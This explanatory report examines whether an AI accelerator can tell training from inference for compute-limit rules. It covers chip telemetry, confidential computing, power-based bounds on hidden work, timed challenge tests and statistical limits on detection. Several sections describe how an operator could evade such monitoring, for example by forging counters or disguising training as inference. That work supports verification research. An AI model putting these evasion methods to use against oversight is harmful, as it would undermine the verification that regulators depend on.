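# Whether a single AI accelerator can tell what workload it is running

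## What an on-chip governor is asked to decide

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large matrix calculations used in modern AI. Companies use the same accelerators to build new AI models and to run finished ones. Several proposed rules would restrict building models but not running them, and some of the proposals rely on the chip itself to report which of the two it is doing. A single accelerator would have to determine this from what happens on the chip and on the wires attached to it, and how much it could determine that way is a technical question. The more it can determine, the fewer inspectors a verifier needs and the less the verifier has to see of the operator's secrets.

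### The chip and its work

The most common accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Policy papers often use one Nvidia model, the H100, as their unit of measurement. It performs up to 989 trillion floating-point operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication, and the computation that went into a model is usually measured in total FLOP. The chip's own fast memory, 80 gigabytes on the H100, sits next to the processor and holds whatever the chip is working on.

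Software sends an accelerator a stream of kernels, small programs that each run as a unit, and never a task as large as "train this model". A kernel might multiply two matrices or add two lists of numbers. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 137 billion FLOP, which an H100 at full speed would finish in roughly a seventh of a millisecond. A busy chip can therefore run thousands of kernels a second without a description of the larger job.

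Big models do not fit on one chip. A model can have a trillion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and at two bytes each the weights alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s. Engineers therefore split the model across chips (sharding), and the chips exchange partial results in collective operations such as the all-reduce, which sums a quantity across all the chips taking part. The traffic runs over fast direct links between neighbouring chips (Nvidia's are called NVLink), over a general-purpose connection called PCIe to the server's main processor, and through network cards to other servers. None of these components has information about the whole system. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected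 to them, and that a server's main processor may lack data on the cluster's layout.

### Training, inference and runs

Training is computation that changes a model's weights so that the model performs better. It proceeds in steps, and an ordinary step has three phases. In the forward pass the chip feeds a batch of examples through the model and computes its outputs; a language model, for instance, produces a guess at the next word of each text. The software then scores the guesses against the right answers. In the backward pass the chip works back through the model and computes, for every weight, a gradient: how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer update then changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

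new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the correction. Developers of large models repeat this step many thousands of times.

Inference is running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs, as a chatbot does when it answers a user. It consists of forward passes and computes no gradients. Some computations don't fit neatly into either training or inference, but most of what data centres do with AI models is clearly one or the other.

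Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a large, broad dataset. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example to make it follow instructions or write better code. Post-training covers fine-tuning and any other training after pretraining. On a chip, pretraining and fine-tuning ordinarily consist of the same three phases.

For most discussions of compute limits, a training run must mean all the computation that leads to one set of weights, regardless of which chips perform it or when. How much to include is partly a matter of convention. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre adds the computation used for fine-tuning to that of the original model. If a model is distilled, meaning it was trained on the outputs of a larger model, he also counts the larger model's training. A week of computation on one set of chips can therefore count toward a total that began on other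 chips a year earlier.

### Rules that need an answer

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known compute threshold in force. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its provider. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model that generates language counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives both figures and notes that the higher one is under review. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

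A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and put training above 10^22 FLOP under monitoring. It would allow inference on models from before the agreement, because the drafters want current AI services to continue, but nobody could put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into one. Allowing inference creates the need for a test, and Scher and colleagues write that chip monitoring starts with establishing whether a chip is running an old model or training a new one.

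Dividing each threshold by the top speed of an H100 shows how these rules relate to a single chip.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Time for one H100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting line | 10^26 | Revoked, January 2025 | about 3,200 years |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | In force | about 320 years |
| Draft treaty, ban on training | 10^24 | Proposal | about 32 years |
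| EU line for general-purpose models | 10^23 | In force | about 3 years |
| Draft treaty, ban on further training of old models | 10^23 | Proposal | about 3 years |
| Draft treaty, start of monitoring | 10^22 | Proposal | about 4 months |

Real chips run below their top speed, so the true times are longer, though 8-bit arithmetic can roughly halve them. Either way, no single accelerator will reach the upper thresholds within its working life. The thresholds apply to runs, and a run that large uses many chips.

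No agreement or law appears to rely on a chip to identify its workload today. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider must notify the Commission of its estimated compute, in some cases before training has finished, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025) list two ways to make the estimate, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. The consequences of a wrong number have grown. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, but the company still supplies the number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them had depended on self-reported figures, with no independent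 technical means of checking them.

International schemes are still only proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four include on-chip verification, always alongside other methods such as inspections. Scher and colleagues, who drafted one of the four, would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. Their reason is that current chips probably contain security flaws that an owner could use to evade remote monitoring. On-chip mechanisms would take over some of the work later, if they mature.

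### The governor

An on-chip governor is a protected component, on or beside an accelerator, that observes the chip's work and issues a verdict based on a rule. Its local record is everything it can observe about its own chip over a period.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest design so far. It would seal the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can access all data and instructions passing in either direction, as well as some of the accelerator's internal state. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside, so the device could no longer sign anything a verifier would accept. A group of states could also load a ruleset and have the guarantee processor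 block whatever the rules forbid. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), also covers cheaper options, including retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware or software alone.

The guarantee processor would document work by issuing "receipts". Suppose three devices each contribute computation to an intermediate result. Each signs a receipt for its share, another guarantee processor adds up the shares, and the developer can then prove that the result took less than some number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. For a finished model, the chain of receipts has to reach back to the random weights that training started from. Such a receipt depends on records from every chip that contributed, not just the one that issues it, and on a method for avoiding double counting.

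David Dalrymple, who conceived the scheme and is one of the report's four authors, originally wanted a more self-sufficient device, one that would apply an agreed ruleset on its own and report to nobody. The report concludes that this is unlikely to be feasible, at least at first. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and for many safety properties nobody yet has a definition precise enough to check automatically. Some information therefore has to leave the device for people or other machines to assess.

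O'Gara and colleagues divide the possible tasks more finely. In compute accounting, a meter on the chip records clock cycles or operations, the chip signs the reading with a private key, and a verifier uses the matching public key to confirm which device produced it. Workload classification sorts jobs into AI and other work, or into pretraining, post-training and deployment, by their pattern of activity. Detailed verification would establish particular facts about a model or its data, such as whether the developer carried out a required safety test. In all of these, the signature shows only that a measurement came from a given chip and that nobody altered it afterwards. Cryptography can't establish whether "high utilisation for six days" means training.

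None of this is close to deployment at the standard a treaty would require. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and cites an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough of the world's chips would have it. Existing accelerators have performance counters that could serve as a stopgap, but engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat.

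### Three meanings of "tell"

The claim that a chip can "tell" what it is running can mean any of three things, and one of them can be true while the others are false.

The most basic claim is that the evidence is present, meaning that the local record differs between the two cases a rule is meant to separate, so a good enough analyst with full access could tell them apart. Sometimes the record doesn't differ. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The computation may be identical whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them. In that case, better sensors or analysis won't help, because the facts that distinguish the two uses are not on the chip.

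A second, statistical claim is that a classifier, a program that sorts workloads by their measurements, is usually right. This doesn't require decisive evidence, only typical patterns. If most training jobs run for days at steady high load, while the load of most inference jobs rises and falls with demand, then load is a useful clue, even though neither kind of job has to behave that way. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They used measurements from clusters as well as from individual machines, and the jobs' owners had no reason to hide anything.

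Whether 95% accuracy is enough depends on the use. A cloud company could tolerate the errors when deciding which customers to call. But if a governor wrongly flags 5% of the inference jobs it checks, then checking 100,000 chips once each, all doing permitted inference, would produce 5,000 false alarms. Such errors would be expensive under the draft treaty, which requires operators to power down hardware that the verification methods cannot clear.

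The most demanding claim is that the governor's verdict stays correct when the operator wants it to be wrong. The operator of a data centre owns the chips, writes or chooses the software, and can study the rule in advance. It might attack the governor and falsify its readings, which sealed enclosures and signed measurements are meant to prevent. It might instead change the workload so that genuine readings lead to a false conclusion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume an opponent with the resources of a major state, and they name classifying chip activity under such conditions as one of the field's core difficulties. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open research questions. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested how accurate workload classifiers remain under deliberate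 evasion. Even high accuracy with cooperative users is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would work under a treaty.

### Four questions for one chip

The rules above require a governor to answer four questions. The draft treaty depends on one of them, whether the chip is training or doing inference. That question also involves the largest difference in what the chip physically does, because only training changes the weights.

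Whether a training job is pretraining or fine-tuning matters because the limits differ. The draft treaty allows 10^24 FLOP for training a new model and a tenth of that for further training of an existing one. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. To apply that test, a governor would have to recognise the job as a modification and know the original model's training compute, a figure that may be years old and belong to another company.

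A model's size, meaning its number of weights, matters because a model's architecture is one basis for estimating training compute, and because a verifier who knows the size can check whether an operator's description of a job is plausible. Size is seldom the legal test. When a model is sharded across chips, a governor may observe only a small piece of it.

The remaining question is whether the chip belongs to a larger training run. If a run of 10^25 FLOP is spread evenly over 10,000 accelerators, each chip performs 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which even the draft treaty would start monitoring. A governor that correctly identified its own work as training and counted every operation would still find nothing over the limit, unless it could also tell that the other 9,999 chips were training the same model.

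## What an accelerator can observe about its own work

The local record ranges in detail from a few sensor readings per second to everything in the chip's memory. More detailed data describes the computation more closely, but it usually takes more effort to collect and exposes more of the operator's private work.

### Physical sensors

Nvidia's chips already report their physical state through a software interface called the NVIDIA Management Library. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a workload classifier from nine of its readings:

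- GPU utilisation, the share of time in which at least one kernel was running
- memory utilisation, the share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the compute units
- the clock speed of the memory
- the rate at which data leaves the chip over PCIe
- the rate at which data arrives over PCIe

Utilisation is a weak measure of how much of the chip is in use, because one small kernel that runs without a break produces a reading of 100% even if most of the chip is idle.

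Every Nvidia GPU since the 2016 Pascal generation provides these readings. Rahman and Tajdari took them once a second and report no measurable slowdown. At that rate, the sensors show averages and totals over thousands of kernels rather than individual operations.

The readings contain no code, weights or training data, which makes them the easiest layer for an operator to accept, but they aren't necessarily harmless. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists earlier studies in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions or from its power and energy readings. It is less clear whether one reading a second would be enough to do this.

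### Performance counters and kernel launches

Performance counters inside the compute units tally events such as executed instructions and memory accesses. They can show, for example, whether a kernel spends its time on arithmetic or on waiting for data. Engineers normally read them kernel by kernel to find out why a program is slow.

Collecting that detail can slow a job greatly. WAVE, a monitoring system, reads 24 counters for each kernel through Nvidia's profiling tool Nsight Compute, and Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. Much of this slowdown comes from the tool, which Nvidia designed for debugging and not for continuous use, so a purpose-built governor could probably read the same counters faster. The counters would still pose a privacy risk. On server processors, researchers have used counter readings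 to recover secret data from virtual machines that were supposed to be protected.

A log of kernel launches would be even more informative. To launch a kernel, software on the server's main processor sends the chip a command that identifies the program, the number of parallel threads and the location of the inputs. For a standard matrix multiplication, the governor could also record the dimensions. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes 2MNK operations, so the governor could calculate the exact count instead of estimating it roughly from power readings.

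Such a log need not be large. At 5,000 launches a second and 100 bytes per entry, it would grow by about 43 gigabytes a day. It also need not slow the chip much if the governor sits on the path that commands already take, as the guarantee processor of Petrie and colleagues would. However, the logged dimensions correspond to the widths of a model's layers, so an operator who hands over the full log reveals much of the model's design. The kernels themselves may also contain optimisations that a company wants to keep secret.

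### Memory and traffic

The contents of the chip's memory are the most complete layer and the most sensitive, because they include the weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. A component inside an H100 can read all 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds, at the memory's maximum rate of about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The workload would have to pause or share the memory's bandwidth during the read. A governor could reduce the exposure by keeping only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.

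The traffic entering and leaving the chip includes users' prompts, training data, finished weights and the contents of collective operations. The management readings give only the volume of PCIe traffic, but engineers can capture its contents with PCIe analysers, devices that sit on the connection and copy whatever crosses it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, note that these analysers are common in the industry. The direct links between chips are much faster, up to 900 gigabytes a second on an H100, so no governor could store a full copy of their traffic for long. It would have to keep summaries, such as the size, time and destination of each transfer. If the traffic is encrypted, an observer on the wire can still record sizes and times but can't read the contents.

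### Who can alter the readings

A reading is useful to a verifier only if the operator can't change it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's GPUs, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity.

A cloud company that monitors its customers controls the host's operating system, so a customer can't easily interfere with the readings, but an operator that owns its machines can. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would apply to such an owner only if the hardware guaranteed that the owner could not switch off the sensors, change their values, or feed invented values into the channel that leads to the monitor. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant read paths and verified monitoring firmware needed for this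 do not exist yet.

### Confidential computing mode

However, Nvidia has built part of the necessary technology for a different purpose. Since the H100, its data-centre chips have had a confidential computing mode, which prevents the owner of a rented chip from reading or altering the customer's data.

In the arrangement Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, the customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. The chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine over PCIe. Traffic between chips is unencrypted in the eight-chip mode for Hopper, the H100's generation, but the newer Blackwell design encrypts it.

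Data in the chip's own memory stays unencrypted, so the processor can work on it at full speed. Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024) describes two firewalls that protect this data, one against the server's main processor and one against neighbouring chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an independent analysis of the H100's version, reports that the protected region can cover about 90% of the memory. To read this memory directly, an attacker would have to open the chip's package and probe the connections inside. The design does not defend against this attack because its designers considered it too impractical. NVIDIA measured minimal slowdown when it ran inference on the language model Qwen 3.5 in confidential-computing mode on Blackwell chips.

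The mode shuts off much of the local record that a verifier could use. NVIDIA disables all performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer is doing. The server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, receives only basic information on the chip's health. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), programs also cannot use a standard function for timing work on the chip, and the eight-chip mode does not support profiling tools.

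A developer mode keeps the encryption and restores the performance counters, but a chip in this mode fails attestation, a procedure that verifies a chip's identity and configuration for an outsider. With the August 2025 software, a verifier therefore cannot have a chip that both passes the standard attestation and has working performance counters.

Attestation is still the part of this system that a regulator would most want to reuse. The chip contains a secret key from the factory, and keys derived from it sign a report of the device's identity, firmware and security settings. The report does not describe the workload. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that the matching report from a protected virtual machine includes a hash of the software present at launch. A verifier could use that hash to confirm that an approved monitoring program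 had started alongside the operator's work. The verifier would still have to audit the program and trust the hardware it runs on.

The hardware may be the harder part, and Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing it the biggest problem with the approach. Nvidia's design is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud company's customers, but less so when the suspected party is a state that keeps the chips in its own building. Monfared and colleagues cite work that has already broken the protections in practice, at low cost.

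### Power as a measure of computation

A verifier can measure power without relying on the chip, by using a meter on the supply cable, which isn't possible for the other readings. Every operation takes energy, and if each took the same amount, the verifier could divide the total energy used by that amount to count the operations.

Kimpson and colleagues investigated how far this idea can go. They describe the chip's power draw as

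power = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is overhead, such as cooling and the current that leaks through idle circuits. The meter gives only the total. The difficulty is that r varies with the number format, the values in the calculation, the distance that data has to travel and the chip's voltage.

In tests on an A100, the generation before the H100, matrix multiplications used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. A reading of 1,000 joules could therefore come from about 51 trillion operations, 1,270 trillion, or any number in between. Most of the range comes from the number format, which changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values in the matrices changed it by a factor of nearly two, and the location of the data changed it by only 4% in these tests.

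A verifier will often have a declared workload, which is the operator's statement of what the chip was running. Kimpson and colleagues assume that this workload really ran, in the declared number format, and that the meter is accurate. They then ask how much undeclared computation could also have run. Their measure, β, expresses that amount as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed over the same period in the declared format.

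Two limits apply to the hidden work. It must fit within the energy that honest work could plausibly have used, and within the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, then

β(h) = the smaller of (s × h + b) and γ × (1 − h).

Here, s is the uncertainty in the energy used by a declared operation, divided by the least energy a hidden operation could use. The term b is the corresponding ratio for the overhead, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. Measurements give an s of about 2.14 and a b of about 0.26, and γ is 2, based on Nvidia's published speeds. The two limits cross at h = 0.42, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. In this worst case, the meter can't rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in total in the declared format.

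This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it sets every unknown to its worst value. Kimpson and colleagues also ran test schedules that the meter would have accepted, and the largest amount of hidden work in them was 0.41. The true maximum for this chip lies between the two figures. It falls if the verifier can establish more, and each row below adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier establishes or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work (β) |
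|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two transformer workloads measured in the study | 0.071 |
| The chip was never in its cold, idle state | 0.059 |

The bound stays near 1 unless the verifier knows the clock speed, in which case it drops to 0.34. No method of establishing the clock speed against an uncooperative operator is ready for use. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator would want to hide and how, so those results are weaker than they look. All the measurements come from the built-in energy counters of A100s. An external meter on the supply cable would also register losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the bound.

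Power draw is more useful for ruling out workloads than for identifying them. For example, a chip that drew only idle power all day was not multiplying matrices at full speed.

### Tests that trust neither host nor chip

Monfared and colleagues consider what a verifier can learn without trusting anything the host or the chip reports about itself. The verifier sends the chip a task with a fresh random input, checks the answer and measures how long it took to arrive. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should be late. The researchers tried four kinds of task on the H100 and the T4, a smaller and older Nvidia chip.

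In the hash puzzle, the chip has to find an input whose hash falls below a target value. It can only guess, so the solving time is random. If the chip makes R guesses per second and each succeeds with probability p, the average time is 1/(R × p), but individual times vary widely. One late answer may be bad luck, so the suggested minimum for a reliable test is about 20 puzzles. On the T4, solving times rose when a small language model using 2 gigabytes of memory ran at the same time, and rose further with a 9-gigabyte model.

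The sequential delay function avoids most of this randomness. The chip repeatedly squares a large number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by another large number. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up the calculation. Solving times varied little and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. They also shifted when language models ran at the same time.

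The third task is matrix multiplication. On the H100 the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns, and one multiplication of that size takes about 70 trillion FLOP, or 71 milliseconds at full speed. The verifier can check that C is the product of A and B without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes far less work. Each check misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so five checks reduce the chance of missing it to at most 1 in 32. Larger language models running on the same chip again caused longer delays.

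The memory-residency test measures memory space instead of speed. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data and asks, at unpredictable moments, for a hash that depends on it. If the data has moved to the server's main memory, the chip has to fetch it over PCIe. In 550 trials, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which made it trivial to tell whether the data had moved. A language model with 72 billion weights was too large to fit beside the test data, so it pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

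In ten-minute trials, the hash puzzles and delay functions noticeably slowed a language model on the same chip because they ran continuously. The memory test had almost no effect on speed or power, but it took up 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The remaining 20 gigabytes can hold at most ten billion weights at two bytes each, so an operator could hardly run a large model normally during this test. Monfared and colleagues set no formal pass marks and did not measure how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss a busy chip.

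Even with good error rates, the tests together could indicate which parts of a chip are in use and roughly how heavily, but not what workload is using them. A late answer means another job is competing for the same part of the chip. The delay function competes for the general-purpose arithmetic units, the matrix task for the specialised matrix circuits, and the memory test for memory space. Training, inference and some scientific simulations can all load the matrix circuits, and two jobs that load them equally will delay the answer equally. The reported trials compared language models of different sizes, but none compared training with inference.

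The tests are better suited to showing that a chip is doing no other work. If it keeps completing the demanding test tasks on time, it has little capacity left for any other work. This holds only if the answers come from that chip. Monfared and colleagues propose a check based on tiny rounding differences between types of GPU, which can identify the model of chip that produced the answers but not the individual chip.

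## When two different workloads leave the same record

A more precise clock would not help a verifier tell apart two jobs that delay a timed test equally. Any instrument can run into this difficulty, and it leads to a general argument against relying on the chip alone:

1. A governor's verdict depends only on its local record and on the rule built into it.
2. Some permitted activity and some forbidden activity can produce the same local record.
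3. The governor therefore gives both the same verdict, and the verdict is wrong for one of them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it establishes only that a governor must make some mistakes. If the shared record almost never occurs, those mistakes will be just as rare.

Reinforcement learning is a realistic example of how training and inference could leave the same record. A model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large fraction of this work is inference. If other chips update the weights, a chip that only generates attempts may do the same computation as one that answers customers' questions.

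Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections. According to the security publication War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union proposed three a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

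### How many errors are unavoidable

Records vary from one run to the next, even for the same job. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of records from permitted work and P₁ the distribution of records from forbidden work. Every detector then obeys

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁).

The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of forbidden cases that it doesn't flag. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. For any set of possible records, such as all those with an average power above 600 watts, permitted and forbidden work each have some probability of producing a record in that set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

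The bound follows almost directly from this definition. The records on which a detector raises an alarm form one such set. Forbidden work produces a record in this set at the detection rate, and permitted work does so at the false-alarm rate, so the two rates can differ by at most the distance. The miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate, which gives the formula above. No analysis of the records can beat this limit, and the best possible detector reaches it exactly, as *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) explains. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), which applies the bound to the monitoring of AI agents, adds that the bound covers everything supplied to the monitor, including any stored reference records.

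Suppose first that the two distributions are identical, so the distance between them is 0. The governor's detection rate then equals its false-alarm rate, as it would if the governor flagged jobs at random. To catch 90% of forbidden jobs, it would have to flag 90% of permitted ones.

Now suppose the distributions overlap by half. A sensor gives one of three readings. Permitted work produces "low" or "medium" with equal probability, and forbidden work produces "medium" or "high" with equal probability. The distance is 0.5, so the two error rates must add up to at least 50%, and the governor's designer can only choose how to divide that total between them.

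| The governor raises an alarm on | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| "high" only | 0% | 50% |
| "high" and a random half of "medium" | 25% | 25% |
| "high" and "medium" | 50% | 0% |

In practice neither distribution is fixed. The operator chooses which forbidden work to run and how to run it, so the relevant distance is the smallest one it can achieve with trade-offs it will accept. Permitted work also differs from one company to another. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that, for software that tries to recognise AI-written text, the usual bounds do not address cases where innocent people differ and nobody knows each person's normal pattern. Likewise, a governor with a low average false-alarm rate could still repeatedly flag one company's unusual but permitted workload.

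### Challenges and longer records

Besides observing the chip, a governor can send it timed challenges, like those of Monfared and colleagues. The argument still applies, because the verdict still depends on a record and a rule, but the record now includes the chip's answers. Two workloads that look alike to a passive observer may delay those answers differently. If the governor also receives information from elsewhere, such as a signed receipt from another chip, its verdict is no longer purely local and the argument does not cover it.

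Waiting for more readings can also help. In the three-reading example, suppose the governor takes ten independent readings instead of one. Permitted and forbidden work look the same only if all ten readings are "medium", which happens once in 1,024 cases. The lowest possible sum of the two error rates drops from 50% to about 0.1%.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) shows that the distance for N independent readings is at least the distance for one reading and at most N times as large. If one reading gives a distance of 0.001, a governor needs at least 500 readings to reach 0.5. The distance stays at zero for any number of such readings if it is exactly zero for one.

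The same paper also shows a weakness of spot checks. If forbidden work takes up a tenth of a chip's time and a verifier inspects one random moment, the distance is at most 0.1, even if anyone who observed the forbidden work would be certain to recognize it.

A chip's power draw in one second is usually close to its draw in the next, so the readings are not independent, and experiments have to show how much a longer record adds. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by an H200, a successor to the H100, and scored it in five-second windows. The detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1% of those in which it was idle. With a new window every second, these rates would produce dozens of false flags in a working day, so Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three of five successive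 windows looked suspicious. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours and caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was barely more accurate with thirty seconds of sensor readings (98.21%) than with five (98.15%). Whatever caused the remaining errors did not average out over thirty seconds.

### The cost of a matching record

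The argument requires only that two records can match, but a regulator also needs to know how hard it would be for an operator to make them match.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can shift this extra energy use around or reduce it by training less, but cannot eliminate it and still update the weights. The extra energy does not identify training by itself, because inference on three times as much text would use about the same amount, and a governor that measures energy may not measure how much text the chip has processed.

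Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested four ways of making training look like inference, using 17 language models, and recorded the current drawn by an H200. The disguises reduced training speed by 28.1% to 69.3%, so a run that normally takes 100 days would take 139 to 326 days. For three of the four disguises, a detector trained on the others still caught the training at least 99% of the time.

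These figures don't establish the minimum overhead of a disguise, because two researchers made only four attempts and a determined operator might find one with less. A government that badly wanted a particular model might also accept a run three times as long. But if a rule is meant to slow development, a disguise that triples the length of a run partly achieves that aim.

### Data the chip cannot read

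Some encryption methods let a chip process data that it cannot read. In a simplified example, a user wants to add 5 and 7 without revealing them, so the user adds a secret 40 to the first number and a secret 90 to the second. The chip receives 45 and 97 and returns their sum, 142. The user subtracts 130, the sum of the two secret numbers, and gets 12, so the chip has done the addition without holding 5, 7 or 12.

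Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to multiplication, which is enough to run a language model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user encrypts a prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the user has the key to the answer. In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Math ∩ Programming, 2026), a developer of Google's software for such programs writes that the computer never gets "even a single bit of information" about the data, provided that nobody has broken the encryption. A governor on the chip would get no more information than the computer does, so it could not enforce a rule about the content of prompts or training data.

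The slowdown from encryption is still large. On 30 November 2026 the Belgian company Belfort Labs released Bel-0, a chatbot that runs an eight-billion-weight model entirely on encrypted data. It produces two tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, the company's chief executive reports in De Poorter (2026), *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that it needs eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. According to Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than an ordinary chatbot and more than 600 times as expensive.

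The gap can be much wider on identical hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds on one H100 to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens with a model of the same size. Without encryption, the main limit is reading 16 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes about 5 milliseconds, so the encrypted version is up to 20,000 times slower. Encrypted processing is getting faster, though. Two months earlier, the program of Fan and colleagues took 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on the same type of chip.

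For now, encryption of this kind hides the data but not the type of work. Fan and colleagues treat the model's design and weights, the length of the prompt and the running time as public. Encrypted computation also needs conspicuously more memory, 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as ordinary computation according to *Rosemary* (2026). A governor could probably recognise it easily, and a treaty could restrict it. Encrypted computation is far too slow to conceal a large training run. These systems perform only inference, but if training were even 70 times slower, a 90-day run would take about 17 years.

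### Missing information and uninterpreted information

A governor can fail because its record lacks the facts needed to tell two workloads apart, or because its rule does not use facts that are in the record. A better rule can fix only the second problem.

In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, the problem was how the detector interpreted the recordings. It caught this disguise only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. When they added a rule that looked for traces of the optimizer update in the same recordings, detection rose to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari saw a similar improvement with their nine sensor readings. Their original classifier caught as few as 6% of the jobs using one of the early disguises. After retraining on other disguises, it caught at least 59% of the jobs for every disguise in that group, including some it had not been trained on.

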